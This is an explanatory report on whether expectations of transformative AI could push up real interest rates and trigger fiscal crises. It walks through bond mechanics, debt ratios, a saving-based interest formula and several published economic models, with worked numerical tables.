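# Could transformative AI trigger fiscal crises through rising real interest rates?

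## The question and the terms it needs

Governments borrow by selling bonds, and the interest they pay depends on what lenders expect of the future. Suppose lenders come to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most human work. Standard economic theory then predicts higher interest rates, possibly years before governments can tax the extra output. Many large states already owe more than a year of national output. The worry that AI could tip some of them into a fiscal crisis, and that the crisis would then damage their handling of AI itself, is a chain of four claims:

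1. Expected growth from AI raises real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting expected inflation.
2. Higher rates raise the cost of public debt before tax revenue catches up.
3. Some states lose the confidence of the people who lend to them.
4. A state in fiscal crisis governs AI worse than it otherwise would.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and a reader can test each one separately for a given country, mostly with published figures. The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about a 25% chance for the whole chain. But the last two links do not depend on AI, because a war or an oil shock that pushed rates up would strain the same budgets.

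If people expect AI to make them much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, and firms that expect large profits from new machines want to borrow to build them. Less lending and more borrowing raise interest rates, and economists estimate the size of the effect with a formula relating growth to rates. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the effect could be weaker or stronger than usual. AI growth might draw in foreign capital and hold American rates down, or it might set off years of spending on computers and power plants and push them up. Official forecasts include very little growth from AI. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade.

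Whether AI makes debt harder to afford depends mainly on timing. In Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026), Rodrigo Valdes, head of fiscal affairs at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that higher interest means governments need "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt", meaning more revenue relative to spending other than interest. That is true if nothing else changes, but AI would change other things, including productivity. Dynan and her co-authors modelled an American economy in which productivity grows half a percentage point faster each year for thirty years. Interest rates rise in that scenario, but federal debt still ends up 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in the official projection, mostly because the model assumes that public spending grows more slowly than the economy. The worry therefore holds only if interest rates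 rise well before revenue does, or if revenue barely rises, as in countries where AI adds little to the economy.

Lenders do not lose confidence in a government at any fixed level of debt. In *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, finds it difficult to name any single level at which debt becomes unsafe. Japan's government owes about twice the country's GDP and has had no fiscal crisis.

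The link between fiscal crises and AI governance depends on governance capacity, meaning the money, staff, political attention and public consent a state needs to make and enforce rules. A finance ministry that has to find savings within weeks may cut the office that tests AI models, and a cabinet at risk of losing power has little time for an AI bill. But such an office costs almost nothing compared with pensions or debt interest, so a government that cared about it could keep funding it.

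### Bonds, prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Suppose a government sells a ten-year bond for $1,000 and promises $40 a year, plus the $1,000 back at the end. A buyer at that price earns 4 percent a year, and this annual return is the bond's yield. If new bonds then start to pay 5 percent, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one. Its price drops to about $923, because at that price the $40 payments and the gain at the end work out to 5 percent a year. A rise in yields is therefore the same event as a fall in the prices of existing bonds.

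The government still pays $40 a year on the old bond, and the investor who holds it takes the $77 loss. Higher yields raise the government's interest bill only as it sells new bonds, either to cover a new deficit or to repay old bonds that fall due (refinancing). Its effective interest rate, the average rate it pays on all its debt, therefore lags market rates by years.

The gap can be wide, as it is in the United States. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts federal net interest at $1,039 billion in 2026 on a debt of roughly $31 trillion, an effective rate of about 3.3 percent. Pereira's *Big economies, bigger bills* reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.31 percent in October. If yields stayed near that peak and the government kept borrowing for ten years at a time, its average rate would gradually rise by about two points as the old bonds matured.

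### Nominal and real rates

The yields that newspapers quote are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for inflation. If a one-year loan pays 4.5 percent and prices rise by 2 percent, the lender of $1,000 gets back $1,045, which buys about what $1,025 buys today. The real interest rate, which is the return after inflation, is about 2.5 percent.

The real rate on an ordinary bond depends on future inflation, which nobody knows in advance. Inflation-linked bonds, which the United States and Britain both sell, remove this uncertainty because the government raises the sum it owes in line with a price index. Take a linked bond of $1,000 that pays 2 percent. After a year of 3 percent inflation, the government owes $1,030 and pays interest of $20.60, so the lender's purchasing power has grown by 2 percent. It would have grown by the same amount with inflation at zero or 10 percent. The market yield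 on such a bond is therefore a real rate that anyone can look up. Subtracting it from the yield on an ordinary bond of the same length gives a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. The measure is rough because investors also want extra return for bearing inflation risk, and because fewer people trade the linked bonds.

The AI argument concerns real rates, so a rise in nominal yields is weak evidence for it by itself, since nominal yields also rise with expected inflation. Nominal yields rose from late February 2026, by as much as 60 basis points (0.6 percentage points) in Britain, and the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026) attributes this partly to higher inflation expectations after war broke out in the Middle East. The distinction also matters for the budget because inflation raises tax receipts and reduces old debt relative to GDP, while a higher real rate does neither.

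### The debt ratio and the primary balance

The same debt is a heavier burden on a smaller economy, so economists use the debt ratio, which is debt divided by the economy's yearly output, or GDP. CBO expects the US federal government to owe investors $32.1 trillion at the end of fiscal 2026, against a GDP of about $31.9 trillion, a ratio of 100.6 percent. Economic growth can lower the ratio even if the government repays nothing. If a government owes 100 percent of GDP and borrows nothing for a year while the economy grows by 4 percent in money terms, it ends the year owing about 96 percent. Interest adds to the debt and raises the ratio, so the debt equation centers on the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate.

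The ratio also depends on which debt one counts. CBO's figure covers what the federal government owes to outside holders. The IMF prefers the gross debt of general government, which includes state and local governments, and on that measure the United States owes about 126 percent of GDP. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare an American figure on the narrow measure with an Italian one on the broad measure.

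The primary balance is revenue minus non-interest spending. It separates the government's current tax and spending choices from the cost of its past borrowing. In CBO's 2026 figures, the federal deficit is $1,853 billion, of which $1,039 billion is interest, leaving a primary deficit of $814 billion, or 2.6 percent of GDP. Over the next ten years, CBO projects that the primary deficit will narrow to 2.1 percent of GDP while the total deficit widens from 5.8 to 6.7 percent. Rising interest accounts for all of that widening, and the projection includes almost no growth from AI.

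A primary deficit does not always raise the debt ratio. Pereira, using IMF projections, reports that a global primary deficit of about 2.6 percent of GDP would hold the ratio steady, because growth still outpaces interest rates in most places. The actual deficit for 2026 is about 3.3 percent of GDP.

### What counts as a fiscal crisis

In this report, a fiscal crisis means that a government can no longer borrow at rates it can pay. It ends in default, emergency cuts, an outside rescue, or inflation that erodes the debt. A budget that gets a little worse each year is not in itself a crisis. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* puts US interest payments at 6.9 percent of GDP by 2056 on CBO's projections, which would be a record. A government could reach that level without ever failing to sell a bond.

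A hypothetical state owes 100 percent of GDP, collects 35 percent of GDP in revenue and has to replace a fifth of its debt this year. If lenders ask for 9 percent interest instead of 4, the extra interest comes to 1 percent of GDP in the first year, which is painful but payable. If the rate stays at 9 percent until all the debt has been refinanced, the extra interest reaches 5 percent of GDP, a seventh of all revenue. But if lenders refuse to lend at any rate the state can afford, it has to find 20 percent of GDP within months, more than half of what it collects in a year. No parliament can raise taxes that fast. A crisis can therefore strike a state that could have repaired its finances over a decade, which is why Valdes, in the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026), urged governments to act "before markets force an adjustment which is more painful".

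The BIS adds that borrowing costs may jump well before debt reaches any long-run limit. Governments depend on banks and investment funds to hold their bonds, and these firms' capacity to do so can shrink in a market panic.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. If a government's central bank buys its bonds to hold yields down, the government can keep borrowing cheaply for as long as people are willing to hold the money created to buy them. Only the inflation that follows shows which side of the boundary it was on.

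### Where the large economies start

US federal debt stands at 101 percent of GDP in 2026. CBO (2026) projects that it will reach 120 percent in 2036, above the record of 106 percent set in 1946, and 175 percent in 2056. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits, notes in *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook* that CBO finished its long-term projection before the Supreme Court ruled a set of tariffs illegal. The projection may therefore include tariff revenue that the government won't collect.

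The April statistical tables in IMF (2026) use one broad measure for all countries so that they can be compared. The primary balances in the table exclude the effect of booms and slumps.

| Country | Gross debt, 2026 (% of GDP) | Gross debt, 2031, projected (% of GDP) | Primary balance, 2026 (% of potential GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 204.4 | 192.8 | −1.9 |
| Italy | 138.4 | 136.1 | +0.9 |
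| United States | 125.8 | 142.1 | −3.5 |
| France | 118.4 | 120.7 | −2.6 |
| Britain | 103.6 | 102.6 | −0.6 |

According to Pereira, the IMF's October update lowers its figure for Japan's debt to 199.4 percent of GDP and raises its figure for the United States to 126.8 percent. Italy has more debt relative to GDP than the United States, but its ratio barely changes because it runs a primary surplus. Japan's ratio falls despite a primary deficit. Asset sales and accounting changes aside, this can happen only while nominal GDP growth exceeds the interest rate on Japan's old, low-rate bonds. France's ratio looks stable by 2031 largely because the IMF assumes that France will tighten its budget as European Union rules require.

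### Five facts about a country

That table gives two of the facts an assessment needs. The debt ratio determines how much a rise in interest rates costs a government. If it owes 100 percent of GDP, each extra percentage point on its effective interest rate costs it one percent of GDP a year. The primary balance indicates how much of the adjustment the government still has to make. The IMF's tables cover 117 countries.

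The third fact is the debt's average maturity, the average time before bonds fall due. Egypt and India each owe roughly 85 percent of GDP, but Egypt's debt has an average maturity of 3.6 years and India's 12.3. On the IMF's figures, Egypt therefore has to repay about 24 percent of GDP in an average year and India about 7 percent. If interest rates rose by two percentage points, Egypt's interest bill would rise by about 0.5 percent of GDP in the first year and India's by about 0.14 percent. Japan's average maturity of about 9.5 years would also slow the rise in its interest bill.

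The currency of the debt also matters. A country that owes $10 billion when a dollar costs ten pesos owes 100 billion pesos. If the peso falls to fifteen per dollar, the debt becomes 150 billion pesos, and inflation at home cannot erode it. Almost all of Japan's debt is in yen, which its own central bank issues. Italy and France borrow in euros, which neither government can create alone. The BIS also counts debt linked to inflation or short-term interest rates as a weakness, and warns that borrowing in its own currency does not fully protect a government from swings in global markets.

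The last fact, and by far the hardest to estimate, is how much the country would gain from AI. In the half-point scenario of Dynan and colleagues, American GDP is about 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. Other countries may gain less and still pay more to borrow, because rises in interest rates spread between countries. The IMF estimates that when extra US government borrowing pushes American yields up by one basis point, borrowing costs elsewhere rise by 0.8 to 0.9 basis points. That estimate is for rises caused by US borrowing. If rises caused by AI growth spread in a similar way, a country that adopted AI slowly would get most of the rise in rates and little of the income to pay for it.

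## Estimating how far AI could raise real interest rates

The extra interest a government would pay because of AI growth, at home or abroad, depends on how far that growth raises real interest rates. Economists usually start their estimates with how households choose between spending now and saving.

### From saving to an interest rate

A household that expects its income to double within ten years values an extra $1,000 more now than it will once its income has doubled, so it saves less or borrows against future income. Economists call this consumption smoothing. One household can do this without affecting anyone else, but most households cannot do it at once, because next decade's output does not exist yet. Somebody still has to hold the bonds and own the factories, so the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to.

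How much real interest rates rise depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The curvature of utility, written θ, measures this. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar if θ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2.

Now suppose a saver gives up a dollar today and gets 1 + r dollars next year. Next year's money counts for less because the saver is impatient, at a yearly rate ρ, and because there is a chance p that humanity dies out and nobody is left to spend it. It also counts for less if the saver is richer by then. Write G for next year's consumption divided by this year's, and E for the average over everything that might happen. The saver is indifferent between spending and lending when

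1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − p) × E[G^(−θ)]

If the logarithm of G follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ, the last term equals e^(−θg + ½θ²σ²). Taking logarithms of both sides, and treating log(1 − p) as −p because p is small, gives

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²σ² + p

Here r and g are logarithmic rates, which differ slightly from ordinary ones (10 percent in logs is 10.5 percent a year). The examples use an impatience rate of 1 percent and ignore uncertainty and extinction for now. If growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, the real rate rises from 3 to 11 percent when θ = 1, and from 5 to 21 percent when θ = 2. Under the formula, a modest AI boom, such as the half-point rise in productivity growth that Dynan and her co-authors modelled, raises the real rate by half a point if θ is 1 and a full point if θ is 2.

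Uncertainty, by contrast, lowers rates, because people who might end up poor save more as a precaution. In an ordinary economy the effect is tiny. If θ is 2 and σ is 2 percentage points, uncertainty takes 0.08 points off the rate, but if σ is 10 points, it takes off 2. The effect can be much larger on long bonds, because an error about a lasting growth rate compounds every year. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which this term grows with the length of the bond. In that version, lenders who are unsure of the long-run growth rate by 3 percentage points either way would accept a yield about 1.4 points lower on a thirty-year bond if θ is 1, and 5.4 points lower if θ is 2.

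The extinction term adds to the rate one for one, whatever θ is. In a forum post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish illustrate this with an extreme case. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of human extinction next year, and otherwise expects no change in income, will borrow $10 at any rate below 100 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the loan will never have to be repaid. It is hard to check whether people behave this way. The three economists' evidence comes from people whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened life expectancy, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. For a finance ministry, extinction risk would be the worst reason for a rise in rates, because it brings no economic growth to tax.

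### Why rates move before output does

The interest rate on a long bond is roughly the average of the one-year rates that lenders expect over its life. Suppose everyone learns today that growth will jump from 2 to 10 percent in five years, and θ is 1. One-year rates stay at 3 percent for five years and then rise to 11 percent. The five-year yield doesn't change. The ten-year yield rises to 7 percent, the average of five years at 3 percent and five at 11. The thirty-year yield averages five years at 3 percent and twenty-five at 11, so it rises to about 9.7 percent. The ten- and thirty-year yields rise on the day of the news, while the economy is still growing at 2 percent and tax receipts are unchanged.

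AI could become a fiscal problem because interest rates would rise before growth does. If they rose together and θ were 1, the real rate would stay one point above growth (3 percent against 2 before the boom, 11 against 10 after it), and the debt ratio would be no harder to hold steady than before. While rates are ahead of growth, a government pays boom-time rates on its new long bonds out of pre-boom revenue. In this simple case, a treasury could avoid much of that cost by selling only short bonds until the boom came, but it would have to refinance all of them at the higher rate if the growth happened elsewhere.

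### What forecasts of AI imply for long-term rates

Because nobody knows when or whether an AI boom will come, Chow and colleagues' post gave each future year its own probability of bringing transformative AI. They took the probabilities from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy: 2 percent a year until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. They assumed that if transformative AI arrived, there was an 85 percent chance that growth would jump to 30 percent a year and a 15 percent chance that humanity would die out. Until then, the economy would grow at 1.8 percent a year. They set θ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent.

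With no chance of transformative AI, the thirty-year real rate in this model was 2.8 percent. With Cotra's probabilities it was 5.9 percent. The result depended heavily on the dates:

| Chance that lenders give to transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
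| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Other assumptions mattered much less. Assuming that AI would certainly kill everyone if it arrived, rather than certainly not, raised the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. A bond is nearly worthless to its holder in either case, because the holder is either dead or so rich that the money makes no difference. Adding a 20 percent chance that the economy would stop growing altogether by 2053 cut the rise in the rate from about 3 percentage points to 2.1.

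Chow and his co-authors then used real interest rates to infer what investors expected from AI. American thirty-year bonds paid a real 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and real rates in their data had never gone above 5 percent. They concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI within ten years, and that anyone who expected it sooner should either reconsider or bet on rising rates. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in twenty years or more, but still held that investors were not expecting 30 percent growth, or even 10 percent, any time soon. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 percent. Growth of 5 percent would be a historic boom, and if lenders came to expect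 it with certainty, the formula would add 3 points to real rates at θ = 1. So even if investors are right to dismiss the most radical forecasts, a large fiscal shock could still lie ahead.

Drawing conclusions about AI from low real rates also assumes that the formula linking expected growth to real rates is right. If expected growth has little effect on real rates, low rates are not evidence about AI.

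### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Economists have often failed to find a strong link between growth and real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found a modest or even negative relationship. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) attributes this to measurement problems. Most researchers estimate the real rate by subtracting expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary bond, and they estimate expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have put expected American inflation at about 3.7 percent, when professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent, so the estimated real rate would have been a percentage point too low. Default risk also distorts historical series, in which real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, probably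 because lenders feared that governments wouldn't repay.

The time horizon also complicates the estimates. Over a year or two, a central bank that raises rates slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth. The relationship in the formula should appear only over a decade or so, once prices and wages have adjusted.

Chow and colleagues therefore used yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed. For a larger sample, they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted ten-year inflation forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters in 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against default. They then compared the resulting real rates with growth forecasts for the same ten years. When forecasters raised their growth forecast for a country by one percentage point, its real rate rose by about half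 a point on average, with individual estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper reports the same positive link with both expected and actual growth.

If the formula holds exactly, that half-point is an estimate of θ, lower than the value of 1 in the forum post. At that value, 8 extra points of growth would raise interest rates by about 4 points, instead of the 8 in the worked example. Errors in measuring growth forecasts would bias the estimate downwards, so the true figure may be higher. When the three economists compared changes over five years, which should reduce the noise, their estimates ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

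I think this is decent evidence that expected growth and real rates are linked, but weak evidence for the size of the link. Expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the variation in how real rates changed. The main regressions also leave out cases where forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a point between surveys, so the evidence comes from small revisions, while AI would cause a very large one. The link reportedly keeps its sign, and mostly its significance, when those cases are included. It is also only a correlation. The 2023 paper describes an unfinished test of causation that uses surprise announcements of valuable patents, which change growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates.

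### Firms that compete for savings

Interest rates also depend on how much firms want to borrow. Suppose a country's capital (its machines, buildings and software) is worth four years of output and earns 32 percent of national income. That is a return of 8 percent a year, or 3 percent after subtracting 5 percent for wear and tear. If AI lets the same capital produce a quarter more output, the return after wear and tear rises to 5 percent. Firms that can still borrow at 3 percent then profit by borrowing to invest, and their borrowing pushes interest rates up.

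How far firms bid up the interest rate depends on how much more households will lend. If households will lend any amount at 3 percent, firms keep building until capital is again worth four years of output, and the return falls back to 3 percent. If households won't lend any more than before, the rate rises to 5 percent and stays there. A one-off gain from AI therefore raises rates mainly while firms are building, but a lasting rise in growth raises them permanently because the capital stock never catches up with output.

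In the long run, the saving route and the investment route give the same interest rate. In the case where growth is 10 percent and savers ask for 11 percent, firms will borrow at that rate only if capital earns 16 percent before wear and tear, which happens when it is worth two years of output instead of four. Keeping capital at two years of output while the economy grows by 10 percent a year requires investing 30 percent of output, compared with 28 percent at 2 percent growth and a 3 percent interest rate. Both routes describe the same market, so adding their effects together counts the same rise in rates twice.

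Before the boom, the effects on saving and investment can differ in timing and even in direction. Households can cut their saving as soon as they expect to be rich, but firms borrow only when they have something to build, as they do now. The BIS describes AI investment as already material relative to GDP and expects it to grow, and in the Mercatus Center interview Halperin pointed to a single bond sale by Meta of about $27 billion. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a February 2026 speech that he expected strong business investment and lower household saving to push up the neutral rate, the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. He had already raised his own estimate of it modestly because of higher productivity.

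If most of the gains from AI go to a few owners, workers who fear for their jobs save more, which pushes rates down, while firms borrow more, which pushes rates up. Andrews and Farboodi cite work showing that good news about future productivity can also lead firms to delay projects that are hard to reverse and have uncertain payoffs, which lowers rates for a time.

### A race to own AI

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds a motive to save that also raises interest rates. In the model, transformative AI arrives in an unknown year. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and AI does all the work that people did before. The wages for that work go to whoever controls the AI labour, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. In the main case, a household with 10 percent more capital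 gets 10 percent more AI labour.

Maresca solved the model with two sets of arrival dates, one based on Cotra's forecasts and one on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from its users. These are the real rates in the first year, in percent:

| Forecast | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | Thirty-year rate, no race | Thirty-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
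| Metaculus | 3.1 | 16.3 | 5.7 | 12.5 |

Without the race, long rates rise and one-year rates barely move, as in the example of the boom five years away. The race makes one-year rates at least triple immediately, so a government could not avoid higher rates by selling short-term bonds until the boom arrives.

Interest rates rise in Maresca's model even though households save more, because capital earns a share of the AI workers and bonds do not. Households would borrow without limit to buy capital if the interest rate did not rise enough to stop them. Meanwhile, the extra capital lowers the return on capital, so the interest rate ends up well above it. The gap is the return that households give up in trying to get a larger share of the AI workers. None of them succeeds, because the households are identical and all save the same amount.

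They also save about 80 percent of output at first, which no country has come close to doing. Maresca calls these saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less. The treatment of bonds matters even more. Someone who could sell government bonds and buy AI shares shortly before transformative AI arrives would lose little by holding bonds until then. If bonds counted towards the race as capital does, they would pay the same return as capital, and all that saving would push the return down. In a later model by Maresca, the safe rate instead falls to near zero although growth rises to 11 percent, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The figures of 10 to 16 percent are best read as showing that a scramble for AI assets could raise short-term rates, not as forecasts to use in budgeting.

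### Choosing numbers for an assessment

To estimate the rise for a budget, a forecaster has to assume a value for θ, the size and date of the boom, and how confident lenders are that it will happen.

Published values of θ differ widely. Chow and colleagues report a usual range equivalent to 0.5 to 5, and mention a study of mortgage choices that implies 10. In this simple formula, the highest values are inconsistent with present interest rates. With θ at 10, ordinary growth of 2 percent would mean a real rate of 21 percent. In a range of 0.5 to 2, the low end is about the average of the cross-country estimates, and the high end is twice the value of 1 that Chow and colleagues and Maresca use in their models.

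Investors' beliefs about AI should affect bond prices in proportion to their wealth, because people with more money move prices more. As a rough guide, if investors who own a tenth of all wealth are certain of a boom and everyone else dismisses it, bonds should trade as if everybody gave it a 10 percent chance. Maresca notes that the published AI forecasts come from people who follow the field closely, and that the average household probably expects little to change.

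The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which growth would rise from 2 to 10 percent five years from now. It shows the rise in the thirty-year real rate, in percentage points, for different values of θ and different probabilities that lenders assign to the boom.

| Chance of the boom | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
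| 100% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

θ strongly affects how far yields rise when lenders are certain of a boom, but it has little effect when they think a boom unlikely, because a bond then gets most of its value from the futures in which the boom never comes and its holder still needs the money. If lenders give a boom a probability q, the yield on a T-year bond cannot rise by more than −ln(1 − q)/T, however fast the economy grows. For a thirty-year bond, that limit is 0.74 percentage points if the probability is 20 percent and 2.3 percentage points if it is 50 percent.

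For a radical change in the economy, the estimated rise in interest rates depends most on how likely lenders think the change is to arrive within the life of the bond. For a modest, widely expected rise in growth, θ matters more. An assessor who thinks a half-point gain in growth is almost certain should therefore calculate the effect with several values of θ, while one worried about full automation should focus on when it might arrive and what lenders believe about it.

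A rise of 0.5 to 3 percentage points in long-term real rates seems a reasonable range for testing a budget. It matches chances of about 10 to 45 percent over twenty years in the forum post, and it leaves out the race. The rise could also come quickly, because investors can change their minds in a few months. In the table, if θ is 1 and lenders raise the chance they give the boom from 20 to 50 percent, the thirty-year rate rises by 1.3 points.

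If today's rates already reflect some expected AI growth, adding the full projected increase to them counts part of it twice. This error may be small, since Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US yields tended to fall around major AI releases.

For a small country that borrows on world markets, the growth rate in the formula should be the one lenders expect for themselves. A California pension fund that expects its members to be richer by 2040 will ask for a higher return on Kenyan bonds too, whatever it thinks of Kenya's prospects.

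## Checking for reasons why safe rates might not rise

The formula for interest rates treats the whole economy as a single household, but the people AI makes rich may not be the people who buy government bonds. Suppose shareholders expect AI to raise their consumption by 12 percent a year, while typical workers expect theirs to fall by 3 percent a year. With θ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent, the shareholders want to borrow at any rate below 13 percent, and the workers want to save at any rate above minus 2 percent.

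If the two could trade freely, this difference would not matter much, because the shareholder would borrow from the worker, spend more now and repay out of later gains until both expected their consumption to grow as fast as the economy. The interest rate would then match the formula. The safe rate can stay flat or fall during an AI boom only if something blocks these loans or people value future money more than the formula implies. The models that predict low rates differ mainly in which of these they assume.

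### Wage earners who can buy only safe assets

In Maresca's 2026 model, some households live on wages and cannot buy shares or other risky capital. In the baseline, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year and the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. According to the abstract reprinted on Marginal Revolution, yields fall slightly on bonds of every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

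Safe rates could fall if workers expect AI to take over their jobs and so save more. *AI could send interest rates higher*, a Blockworks financial newsletter, quotes Maresca describing them as saving "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Because these workers cannot buy a share of the AI companies, they put their savings into safe assets. More money is available to lend but few people want to borrow, so the safe rate falls until the market clears.

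When the safe rate is zero and shares return over 20 percent, owners have a reason to borrow and buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. Either risk or a limit on borrowing must hold them back. For risk alone to make an owner who expects 12 percent growth accept a zero rate, the yearly standard deviation of consumption would have to be about 51 percentage points under the formula if θ is 1, or 29 if θ is 3. It is about 2 in an ordinary economy.

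If borrowing limits are what keep rates low instead, the government becomes the main borrower, and the rate depends on how much it borrows. Suppose wage earners receive half of national income and save an extra 5 percent of their income. Their new lending would be worth 2.5 percent of GDP a year, about the size of the American primary deficit but less than half of the total deficit. A government with very large deficits could use up those savings, and its rates could rise anyway.

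The result depends most on the assumption that workers can't buy shares. A worker whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies is partly protected against losing their wages to AI, so they need bonds less.

### Wealthy people who like to hold wealth

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a lower interest rate that doesn't depend on workers being frightened. Workers in this model spend all their wages and own nothing. Capitalists own everything and value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, so they save more as they get richer and accept a lower return. Once the economy has stopped growing, the interest rate settles at ρ/(1 + mW), where ρ is impatience, W is the capitalists' wealth and m is how strongly they want to hold it. If ρ is 4 percent and mW is 1, the rate is 2 percent. If their wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1 percent.

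AI does work that people used to do, which moves income from workers to capitalists. Once there is enough AI capital, capitalists are rich enough to accept the low return on all of it, and the economy keeps that much capital. But the economy can't reach that level by itself, because while capitalists are poorer they demand a higher return than new capital would pay.

In Caballero's account, a spell of excessive optimism gets the economy over this gap. Investors believe that AI capital earns more than it does and bid up its price, and firms build quickly. The real interest rate rises during this phase. The optimism fades as actual returns disappoint. If firms have built enough by then, share prices fall but the data centres remain, and the interest rate ends up lower than it was before the boom. If investors learn the truth too early, prices crash and the economy drifts back to where it began.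 If they learn fast enough, no amount of initial optimism can get the economy over the gap.

Wages never fall below their starting level in either case, because they depend on how much ordinary capital there is for each worker, human or artificial, and that ratio holds steady or rises as AI spreads. A low interest rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that pay is falling, though workers' share of national income still falls.

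In this model, the government pays higher interest during the building phase and can refinance more cheaply only afterwards, so over the first few years the model supports the worry about AI and public debt. It is of little use for studying a lasting rise in growth, because its economy ends up richer but no longer growing. It also has a single interest rate and no separate government bond, so it cannot show whether safe rates would fall further than others. Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so the size of the fall in rates remains uncertain.

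There is decent evidence that the rich save more. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* reports research by Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, who found that the top tenth of Americans by income save at a far higher rate than everyone else and that their rate has grown faster. They consider this a key cause of the low interest rates of recent decades.

### Saving against an uncertain future

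Precautionary saving, the σ term in the formula, could also hold rates down, especially on long bonds. If average growth over T years has a standard deviation of s, uncertainty lowers the yield on a T-year bond by ½θ²s²T.

Suppose lenders raise their forecast of average growth over the next thirty years from 2 to 10 percent. Uncertainty about growth would cancel the whole rise in the thirty-year safe rate if the standard deviation of that forecast, s, were about 7.3 percentage points with relative risk aversion, θ, at 1, or 5.2 points with θ at 2.

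The bell curve implied by an error of 7 points either way includes some terrible outcomes, and bonds are most valuable in those. With θ at 1, half of the bond's value comes from the roughly 1.4 percent of futures in which the economy shrinks by at least 6 percent a year for thirty years, to about a sixth of its size or less. A government in that position would probably not repay its bonds, so they would offer little protection. Uncertainty about the whole economy is therefore a weak reason to expect low rates.

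Uncertainty about one's own job is a better reason for safe rates not to rise. Suppose a worker's consumption grows by 2 percent in a normal year, but each year there is a 2 percent chance that AI will cut it in half. That risk lowers the worker's break-even interest rate by about 2 points if θ is 1, and by nearly 6 if θ is 2. National statistics would show little of this, since only a few people suffer the loss in any year while the rest save in case it happens to them.

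PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that the technology boom of the late 1990s raised incomes widely, whereas today's share prices suggest that a small group of owners will collect most of the gains from AI. Workers who fear displacement may then buy safe assets, which would hold rates down. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in forecasts that favour bonds, though its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest. The strength of the effect should depend a good deal on a country's welfare state, because people have less need to save for unemployment when benefits are generous.

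### Goods that do not exist yet

The formula also assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates*, objects that growth also changes what people can buy. If AI brings much better goods, a dollar may be worth more to people in the future than it is now, and they would save to buy those goods. Interest rates could then fall as AI approaches.

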